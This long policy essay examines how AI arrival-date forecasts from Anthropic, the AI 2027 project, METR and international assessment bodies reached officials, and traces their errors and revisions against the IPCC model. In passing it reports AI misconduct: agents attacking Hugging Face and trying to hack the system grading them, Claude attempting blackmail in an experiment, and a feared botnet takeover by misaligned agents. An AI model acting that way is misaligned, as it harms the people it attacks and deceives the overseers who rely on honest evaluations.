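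Anthropic's estimate of electricity demand was easier to check than its arrival date, because the estimate had steps that an energy economist could dispute and the date came without any. In its March submission, the company projected that training one leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and that all the leading developers together would need tens of gigawatts more. It proposed a target of 50 gigawatts. Clark (2025) repeated that figure in *Testimony of Jack Clark*. At the hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres said that all the new generating capacity built in the United States in 2024 came to a little over 50 gigawatts.

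### Von der Leyen's "next year"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went further than any member of the House committee by presenting a company date as her institution's own expectation. On 20 May 2025 she told the EU's annual budget conference that, when the current budget was negotiated, "we" had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* has a fuller quotation, in which she uses the change to argue that the budget must be able to respond fast, because nobody can know where innovation will lead by the end of the next budget period.

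The Commission disclosed the basis for the date only after what critics called a lengthy process. According to their open letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), the disclosure showed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. All three men's companies gain when governments and investors expect rapid progress.

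Public statements by two of them do not agree on 2026. In testimony to a House subcommittee, CSET quoted Amodei as saying that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and Altman as saying that AGI would probably arrive during this president's term. Von der Leyen's year is the earliest in that span, though "approach human reasoning" is a lower bar than either man's. The comparison with 2050 is harder to defend. If the older date came from a survey or a model, part of the 24-year shift came from changing the kind of source rather than from progress in AI.

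The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter on 10 November 2025 with 73 signatures, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that the scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, examine companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. They also warned that unfounded hype was feeding a speculative bubble and that relying on technology executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate them, according to The National (2025).

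The letter's complaint about sources is strong. Its objection that the executives' statements lack "formal proof" is weaker, because no forecast has such proof, including the IPCC climate projections that the Commission accepts. The 73 signatories agreed to sign a protest and are not an assessment panel either. In September 2023 von der Leyen called for a global AI panel similar to the IPCC, with scientists, independent experts and technology firms (ANSA, 2023), but twenty months later she took her arrival date from AI companies.

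Her speech counts as first-degree uptake by a very senior official. It would count as third-degree only if budget documents cited the date. Her argument for a flexible budget hardly depends on the date, since someone who thought human-level AI might come at any time before 2040 would want flexibility too.

### Six to twelve months

By autumn 2026, company leaders were predicting when particular dangers might arrive. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability. He also thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached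 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

Amodei's first piece of evidence was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded them. METR investigated the incident independently, so officials could check this part. But the incident shows how some agents behaved in the summer of 2026, and the forecast of 6 to 12 months depends on how fast such agents improve. On that question, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he cited the companies' own accounts. METR later estimated that research at Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical pace, which gives his claim some outside support but doesn't provide a date for a botnet.

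This story also changed when news outlets retold it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the attack as one agent misbehaving in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an experiment by the two companies. An official who read only these accounts would not learn that one company's agents had attacked another company.

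On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI without people. Anthropic would first set its own limit, waiting 14 days before using a new leading model for research on its successors. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters.

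Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a wait of 14 days almost laughably short. He assumed that six more generations of models would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, near the low end of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Both totals overstate the delay, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

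### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Few reporters mentioned the appendix to Clark's testimony, but it contains the best argument for listening to companies. Anthropic had tested how much various models could speed up the training of another AI model. Claude Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, achieved a median speedup of 26%, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, achieved 200%. An updated model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 8.5%, and an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. These figures bear directly on Moran's question about automated research, and only a company with its own private tests could have given them to Congress in 2025. A committee could have asked Clark whether he based his date on results like these, and whether government testers could repeat them.

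In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, give another reason to take insiders seriously. More than 1,300 employees from every leading American AI company signed a letter asking the government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan remain unsure whether the companies are close to full automation, but they favour precautions that would do little harm if the insiders turn out to be wrong.

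But a near arrival date strengthened the case for almost everything Anthropic was asking for. The company wanted tighter export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors, as well as more electricity and faster government purchasing of AI. It was already selling a version of Claude to intelligence agencies. Representative Ashley Hinson asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest in helping to shape national policy, given its staff's past roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark answered that the company's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology, but he described no procedure for handling conflicts.

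Executives' behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit very well with the crude version of this objection, that they predict fast progress to raise their share price. Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But its shares rose about 8% on the day of his second essay, so a call for restraint need not hurt a company financially. Belief can also bias forecasts without a financial motive, because people who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to join AI companies.

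Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interest. Clark's account of Claude attempting blackmail in an experiment that Anthropic had published went somewhat against his interest, but the arrival date he gave did not.

### The dates fall due

As of early December 2026, nobody can say whether von der Leyen's forecast for the year was right, because she named no test of human reasoning and did not say how close AI had to get to count as approaching it. A generous reader could say that AI already met her description when she spoke.

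Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, which has four properties, is easier to check, though the forecast window runs into 2027. On whether AI matches Nobel Prize winners, Amodei wrote in November that it was surpassing people "in domain after domain", but METR's staff got no useful ideas when they asked models to design new evaluations. It looks doubtful that AI can use every digital interface, because METR found it far weaker at visual computer use than at software. The requirement to work alone for hours, days or weeks is partly met, but OpenAI's agents working alone still failed at most of the company's research tasks that would take a person a few hours. That falls well short of a capable employee trusted with weeks of work. Some systems can already operate equipment through digital connections, and the definition sets no standard for how well they must do it. On a strict reading that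 requires all four properties together, powerful AI had not arrived.

Amodei had already moved the early end of his range. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further, and that the timing deserved an essay of its own. He mentioned METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take humans about four hours with 50% reliability. Going from four hours to a 40-hour week takes log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That is 13 months if the task length doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. This happens to match his one to two years, but he did not present this calculation, and an AI that fails at half of its week-long tasks would still be far below the level of a Nobel Prize winner.

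Clark's word "buildable" makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, since a company can always say that it could have built something but chose not to. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January as part of its slowdown. If powerful AI does not appear in early 2027, the company could cite that delay.

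## Errors and revisions that came out after officials had taken up the forecasts

The AI Futures Project published the code and a long methods appendix with *AI 2027*, so outsiders could check its dates, which they cannot do with a company's forecasts. They found mistakes, and fixing these, along with a few small improvements by the project, moved the median date in one version of the model by more than two years. Vice President Vance had already said in May 2025 that he had read the essay, and the most thorough critique did not appear until late June.

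### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 blog post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists the median forecasts that Kokotajlo and Lifland had given for AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table combines those forecasts with the other main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
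| 3 April 2025 | *AI 2027* comes out. Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028 and Lifland's is 2031 |
| May 2025 | Vance says he has read it |
| 8 June 2025 | Lifland posts a revised timeline model |
| 19 June 2025 | titotal publishes a long critique, mostly of the original model |
| July 2025 | Lifland's median moves to 2033 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo's median moves to the end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo now says "around 2030", and Lifland 2035 |
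| December 2025 | The project releases a new model, the AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The project's dates move slightly earlier again |
| 10 November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody slows AI down |

The last three rows concern different milestones from the earlier rows, so they are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. Lifland attributed his July revision partly to corrections in the model and partly to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In April 2026, AI Futures Project said it had moved its dates earlier partly because it had switched to METR's newer set of time horizons.

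In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By July, with more data, their estimate had risen to about 75%.

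### A curve that reaches infinity

The original model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, only much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds four times out of five. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double for the first time. In some simulations, every later doubling also took 4.5 months. In roughly 40% of all simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

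That accelerating curve was the main target of titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. As in the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Here the first n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months,

which can never exceed 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, and the starting horizon has no effect on when it happens. The next table gives the time each curve takes to reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

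| Starting 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 203 months | Just under 45 months |

An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do nothing. Starting from that horizon instead of 15 minutes delays the result by more than 13 years on the steady curve, but by only 16 months on the accelerating curve.

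A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had tried the nanosecond start in the project's own code. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many simulations used slower curves. The essay took its title from the most likely year, which the starting data barely affected.

The model also held the 10% fixed in every simulation, although most of its inputs varied and this one was among the most influential. Lifland's June revision let it vary. METR's 11 data points could not settle the question either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. The curves matched the past almost equally well, but for 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

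The model also mishandled AI's help with research. It assumed AI was already making progress about 1.1 times as fast, and that this factor would rise as AI improved. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, the factor fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean research had sped up by about two-thirds since then. Nikola Jurkovic, who had supplied one of the two main sets of inputs, had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

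A chart in the essay was also misleading. It appeared to show the model's curve passing through METR's data, but Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve and that it was meant to give only a rough sense of the forecast. The chart also left out the two earliest AI models and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had since posted versions of the chart with newer results added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. The critic also wrongly accused the write-up of a falsehood over a parameter that it had listed, and later withdrew the accusation and apologized.

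### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it came out, and the project replied to it in a comment soon afterwards. A full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, followed late in 2025. The project, which had offered bounties for finding errors, paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and fixing the fault in the research speedup accounted for nine months of that change. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

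The forecasters kept the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of computation is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. They also argued that long tasks depend on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can handle a thousand-year project has most of the skills for a two-thousand-year one, so later doublings should be easier. In hindsight, they thought they should have given accelerating growth more weight than the 45% they had assigned it.

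These are reasonable grounds for expecting the curve to bend upwards eventually, but they don't show that it has started to or that each doubling should take 10% less time. The original write-up expressed more doubt about infinite horizons, because METR scores an AI on how often it succeeds rather than whether it outperforms people. An AI that beats everyone but fails more often on longer tasks would have a finite horizon. The forecasters also admitted that they had not tested the model against past data before publishing it, and "got lucky" when the corrected version of the accelerating curve fitted the past fairly well.

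The reply described revisions of this size as normal in a young field, and noted that a key error in Davidson's takeoff model had moved its median by about ten years. That is true, and a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still justify a good deal of preparation. But an official told that this was more likely than not had heard a much stronger claim than the corrected model supported.

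By the following summer the forecasters had moved closer to titotal's position. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way to predict when the automated coder would arrive, partly because people disagreed so much about the shape of the curve. The three now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work at AI companies.

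In the simple version of this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. This date depends heavily on the starting value. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4, which would move the date up to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push the date back to spring 2030.

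Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave much the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person guessed the inputs for all three. The forecasters said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their inputs, but admitted they might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

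### How the later dates reached the press and the White House

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Other outlets covered the story widely. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* kept the point that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the forecasters had longer timelines. Antena 3's Romanian version, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), reported that the forecasters had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

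AI Futures Project objected that several of these stories compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. Some also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but the default display used Lifland's inputs, a setting the project has since changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years rather than the seven a reader might infer from "2027" and "2034". The project accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

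Revisions also took time to reach readers. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported to a business audience that the forecasters had pushed their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032. That same month, the forecasters moved their dates for the automated coder more than a year earlier.

White House advisers reacted to signs of slower progress, in some cases before the project's main revisions. David Sacks dismissed a rapid takeoff in a post in August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, went further and wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". Neither statement follows from that summer's evidence. A disappointing model could make AGI in 2027 less likely, but it could not disprove a forecast with a median of 2028 or 2031.

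In November, after Kokotajlo said his own estimate was now around 2030, Krishnan suggested on X that a forecast called *AI 2027* should change its branding, or at least make a change bigger than a footnote. His criticism of the title was reasonable, but he treated the forecasters' most likely year as a prediction that had already failed. His comment is also policy uptake of the first degree, because he is an official and was citing a revised forecast.

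Officials seem to have paid less attention when the forecasts moved back towards earlier dates. Krishnan was still in the White House when the project published its April update. He left at the end of June, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*, before the August and November updates. There is no public sign that he or Sacks withdrew their earlier remarks after the dates became earlier again, or that Vance commented on the errors in the model. Their private briefings may have been more up to date.

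An adviser who doubts that AGI is near has reason to mention a forecaster's retreat but little reason to mention the reversal, and people who expect AGI soon have the opposite incentive. Any single revision quoted in a political argument is therefore good reason for distrust, especially when it comes from forecasters who revise as often as these do. Kokotajlo's implied median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. A citation needs to include the predicted date and at least the month in which the forecast was made.

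### METR's correction and the choice of trend

METR has revised its time horizons too. Its 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. In January 2026 METR published a new table based on a revised set of tasks, which put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

All three of the newer figures come from the same table, and they differ because progress had sped up. People who expect the recent pace to last will use 89 days, while those who think it was temporary will use a longer average. METR had suggested in its 2025 paper that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost.

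In March 2026 METR corrected the statistical modelling behind its time-horizon estimates, which lowered them by up to 20% for recent AI models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

An error of that size has little effect on a forecast date. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.8 doublings (log2(167/12)), and a 20% cut in the starting value adds about a third of a doubling.

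| Doubling time | From 12 to 167 hours | Delay from a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | About 1 month |
| Four months | 15 months | Just over 1 month |
| Seven months | 27 months | Just over 2 months |

The correction changes the wait by one or two months, much less than the choice of trend, which changes it by up to 16. An official who heard only that METR had overstated its results by a fifth might reasonably have expected a much bigger effect. The ordinary uncertainty in METR's measurements also matters more than the correction. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of two, that is one doubling, which adds or removes three to seven months.

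In the example, 3.4 of the 3.8 doublings also lie above 16 hours, where METR considered its values unreliable. Forecasters who made this calculation therefore had to assume that the trend would continue through a range METR could hardly measure. The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 measurements reduce this problem, but forecasters extrapolating from the older tasks would not have learned that models did worse where the work required judgment.

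The forecasters' November revision relied instead on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used an AI speedup of about 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). They calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The ends of METR's range would give speedups of about 1.2 and 2.4, so the revision depends heavily on a central estimate that outsiders cannot reproduce.

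Even Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, had previously given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The team published the new forecast quickly because it thought the matter was urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked readers to report any they found, but thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Officials could again read the forecast before anyone outside the team had time to check it.

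### What a panel would have caught

An assessment panel would probably have objected to the accelerating curve. Comparing rival models is a large part of such a panel's job, and comparing this curve with a steady one would soon have shown how much the result depended on the choice between them. The IPCC faced a similar problem with the hot climate models and brought in other evidence instead of relying on the models' own spread. There was less other evidence for AI, so a panel might have been able to do little more than publish a wider range, though that would still have given Vance more information than the year in the title did.

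A competent referee should also have asked why the model treated the 10% and the 15 minutes as certain. IPCC authors would probably have caught the confusion between the most likely year and the median, because they have to attach a stated probability to a word like "likely". Newspapers could still have confused the two, but an assessment would have given them a clear sentence to quote.

A review might not have caught the fault in the research speedup. titotal found it by running the model backwards, which reviewers who only read a report would not do. One blogger who tried the code recalled, in *The practical value of flawed models*, setting the probability of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strange the curve was. A panel that rebuilt the model might have found the fault, but a panel that asked for written comments probably would not have.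 It would probably also have missed METR's error, since it would have started from METR's published values, as the forecasters did. Many of the 2026 changes came from new evidence that was not available to any earlier review.

Public criticism came quickly. The critique by titotal appeared 11 weeks after the essay, about a month after Vance's interview, and Lifland had changed his forecast by July. For an IPCC report, the first expert review alone takes eight weeks, partway through a process that takes years. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get criticism this good is to post a long wrong answer online and listen to the replies. The project paid $1,000 in bounties, much less than a panel would cost.

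But nobody had arranged for titotal, a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI, to do this work. Titotal at first meant to ignore the essay and wait for its predictions to fail, but took on the work in their spare time because the essay kept spreading. A forecast that goes straight into a private briefing, without a million readers, may never get such a critic.

The AI Futures Project invited reviewers before publication, but they gave far more attention to the story than to the timeline model. An editor could have sent the model to people who would run the code. Once the errors were public, the corrections appeared on the same blogs and forums as the original arguments, where the forecasters and their critics would see them, but nobody was responsible for sending the corrections to Vance's office.

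## What the AI assessment bodies do with timeline forecasts

By 2026 two international bodies were assessing AI for governments, and their job included telling officials when the evidence about AI's progress changed. One produces the International AI Safety Report, and the other is a scientific panel of the United Nations. Both describe how fast AI has been improving, and the first also sets out what might happen by 2030. But in those passages neither body compares the published timeline models or derives a range of dates from them, whereas IPCC authors derived a range of warming from the hot climate models and other evidence.

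### An annual report under one chair

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a shared account of the science of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has led it from the start. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. Bengio added a note about strong test results that OpenAI announced after the writers had finished in early December 2024. A yearly report could not keep up with such changes, so the team published two short updates in autumn 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

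Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback on the draft. The writers decided which comments to use, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text. A government that disliked a sentence could ask its nominee to object, but could not block the sentence as a delegation at an IPCC approval session can. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed the draft, and had no veto either.

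Government backing therefore means less for this report than for the IPCC's. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, but the report carries a disclaimer that its findings do not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition but is missing from the 2026 list, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the new edition. The refusal probably reduced the report's standing somewhat in the country with the most advanced AI companies, but it is unlikely to have changed the text much.

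The team had enough expertise to compare timeline models. Its writers included Davidson, who built the takeoff model for Open Philanthropy, and Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. Lifland was an informal reviewer.

### Four futures without probabilities

Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts about how AI will progress up to 2030. They present four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and treat all four as plausible.

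| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own errors |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own |

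The OECD doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. IPCC authors don't assign them to emissions scenarios either, but governments can largely decide how much their countries emit, and the authors estimate the warming that would follow from each scenario. The OECD's scenarios describe the outcome itself. A finance ministry can't tell from the word "plausible" whether human-level AI by 2030 has a 2% chance or a 30% chance.

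The probabilities in the chapter come from outside surveys. In a pilot study by METR, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Bengio and colleagues report both figures without deciding which group deserves more weight.

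They also cite experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who gave AI an even chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. Five months later the UN panel reported a top score of 88%. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast already looked far too cautious.

The chapter describes the disagreement about takeoff fairly. It draws on a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Davidson about whether automated AI research could speed itself up, and on essays from the research group Epoch AI about whether slow, large experiments would limit that effect. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is very little empirical understanding of such feedback loops. But the 89 works that the chapter adds to the reference list do not include *AI 2027*, Cotra's biological anchors report or Davidson's takeoff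 model. When the planning phase ended in July 2025, titotal had already shown how little one of the *AI 2027* curves depended on its starting data, and Lifland was moving his median later. The writers could have told ministers about this without endorsing anyone's date.

The chapter is also inconsistent about how much training computation could grow by 2030. The key points give 125-fold, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth produces 125-fold over three years and roughly 3,000-fold over five (5³ = 125 and 5⁵ = 3,125), but the chapter doesn't explain why it uses both figures.

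A second mistake matters more to regulators. Bengio and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training two to six times more efficient each year, and write that progress at the top of this range could cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. But a sixfold yearly gain over four years would cut it by a factor of about 1,300 (6⁴). Twofold and threefold yearly gains would cut it by factors of 16 and 81, so the published figure fits the lower part of the range. A legislator who used that figure to set a compute threshold would expect it to go out of date more slowly than the chapter's own estimate allows. Dozens of reviewers evidently missed this, much as IPCC reviewers missed the mismatched warming ranges in the 2021 report.

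### Forty members and six weeks

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two members are still American, because members do not represent governments. Their terms last three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

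The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026 and had full discretion over its content. Members broadly agreed on the text but did not have to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. According to a United Nations transcript, she called the findings "the minimum we all agree on".

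That way of working suits a measured trend better than a timeline forecast, because much of the useful information in a forecast lies in its extremes. In Lifland's forecast for the automated coder, these were mid-2027 and 2085. Forty people seeking common ground will tend to drop both. IPCC authors also seek consensus, but they kept the hot models to describe an unlikely and dangerous outcome. Still, leaving out contested dates may have helped the report, since a forecast of takeoff by a particular year might have divided the members and given hostile governments an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the report.

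The panel gives no dates when it discusses where AI is heading. It divides the future into a short term of larger models and early agents, a medium term of AI that can reason about causes, and a long term of "self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration. The panel adopts this last stage, the central idea of the takeoff models, without giving a probability or a source. Elsewhere it says that "some forecasters" expect AI that writes AI companies' code to speed up progress, but it does not name them.

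The panel also lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, biological weapons, the environment and the effectiveness of regulation. The list does not include when AI will reach a given capability or how fast it will then improve. The panel presents the list as examples, so the omission may be an oversight. It is still surprising, because Bengio's other team had put the lack of evidence for forecasting first among the gaps in its chapter on 2030.

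Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

### How seven months became "four to seven"

One number in both documents, the doubling time of AI's time horizons, goes back to METR's 2025 paper. The wording changed at each step.

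| Where it appeared | Doubling time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's paper, 2025 | About seven months since 2019, perhaps less since 2024 | 50% |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | About seven months | Mostly 80%, sometimes 50% |
| UN panel's chart, July 2026 | 6.6 months, then 4.6 since October 2024 | None given |
| UN panel's summary, July 2026 | Four to seven months | None given |
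| Bengio at the launch, July 2026 | "every few months according to some metrics" | None given |

Bengio and colleagues kept most of the caveats. They warned that AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many workplaces, and that the test tasks lack the incomplete information and coordination problems of real software work. But in the chapter on 2030 they left out METR's suggestion that growth might have sped up since 2024.

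This omission affects one of the chapter's main findings, that on current trends AI will be able to do software tasks lasting several days by 2030. The projection starts from 30-minute tasks, which the best systems could complete 80% of the time. If that task length doubles every seven months, it reaches about 58 hours, or seven working days, after four years; if it doubles every four months, it reaches about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

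The starting point was also going out of date. The chapter on current capabilities gives the 50% horizon as just over two hours, but METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the report, was about 12 hours.

The UN panel restored the faster growth but presented it misleadingly. The two figures in "four to seven months" are doubling times for different periods, but the range looks like a margin of error around one steady rate. A reader who takes the midpoint gets five and a half months, which is slower than the recent pace in the panel's own chart. The range is also much wider than it sounds. Over three years, task length grows about 35-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 512-fold with a four-month one.

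The summary attributes the whole range to "one study". The chart's lower figure, 4.6 months, comes from an Epoch AI web page analysing METR's data and would normally round to five. Other estimates are close to four months, so the panel may have had one of those in mind.

The panel kept some hedges, limiting the claim to "certain software tasks" and making its extrapolation conditional on the trend continuing. It dropped the success rate, the error bars and METR's warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the next sentence of the summary, the panel predicts that agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, which is longer than 16 hours. A minister could reasonably take "complete" to mean that agents will reliably finish such tasks, rather than finish them about half the time.

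The panel's confidence that progress is speeding up also varies. In its science section, it calls the improvement "potentially accelerating". In its opening section, it says that measurements show acceleration and cites a paper in which METR had only raised the possibility. Ressa said without qualification at the launch that the pace was accelerating, and later measurements suggest she was right. The Reuters account that The Standard printed does not mention the doubling time.

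### The two bodies beside the IPCC

The table compares both bodies with the IPCC on the functions that make its projections hard for governments to ignore, and on speed.

| | IPCC physical science report, 2021 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Compares climate models that ran the same experiments | Presents trends, surveys and four scenarios, with no comparison of timeline models | Charts two measures of past progress, with no comparison of timeline models |
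| Weighing evidence | Combines models with other evidence by a published method | Gives arguments for faster and slower progress, with no combined estimate | Reports what members broadly agree on |
| Stating confidence | Uses fixed terms tied to probabilities | Uses ordinary words such as "plausible" and quotes other people's probabilities | Uses ordinary words such as "potentially" |
| Government approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | None, though governments nominate advisers | None, though the General Assembly appoints members |
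| Speed | Three and a half years after the selection of authors | About a year after the previous edition, with two updates in between | Five months after the appointment of members |

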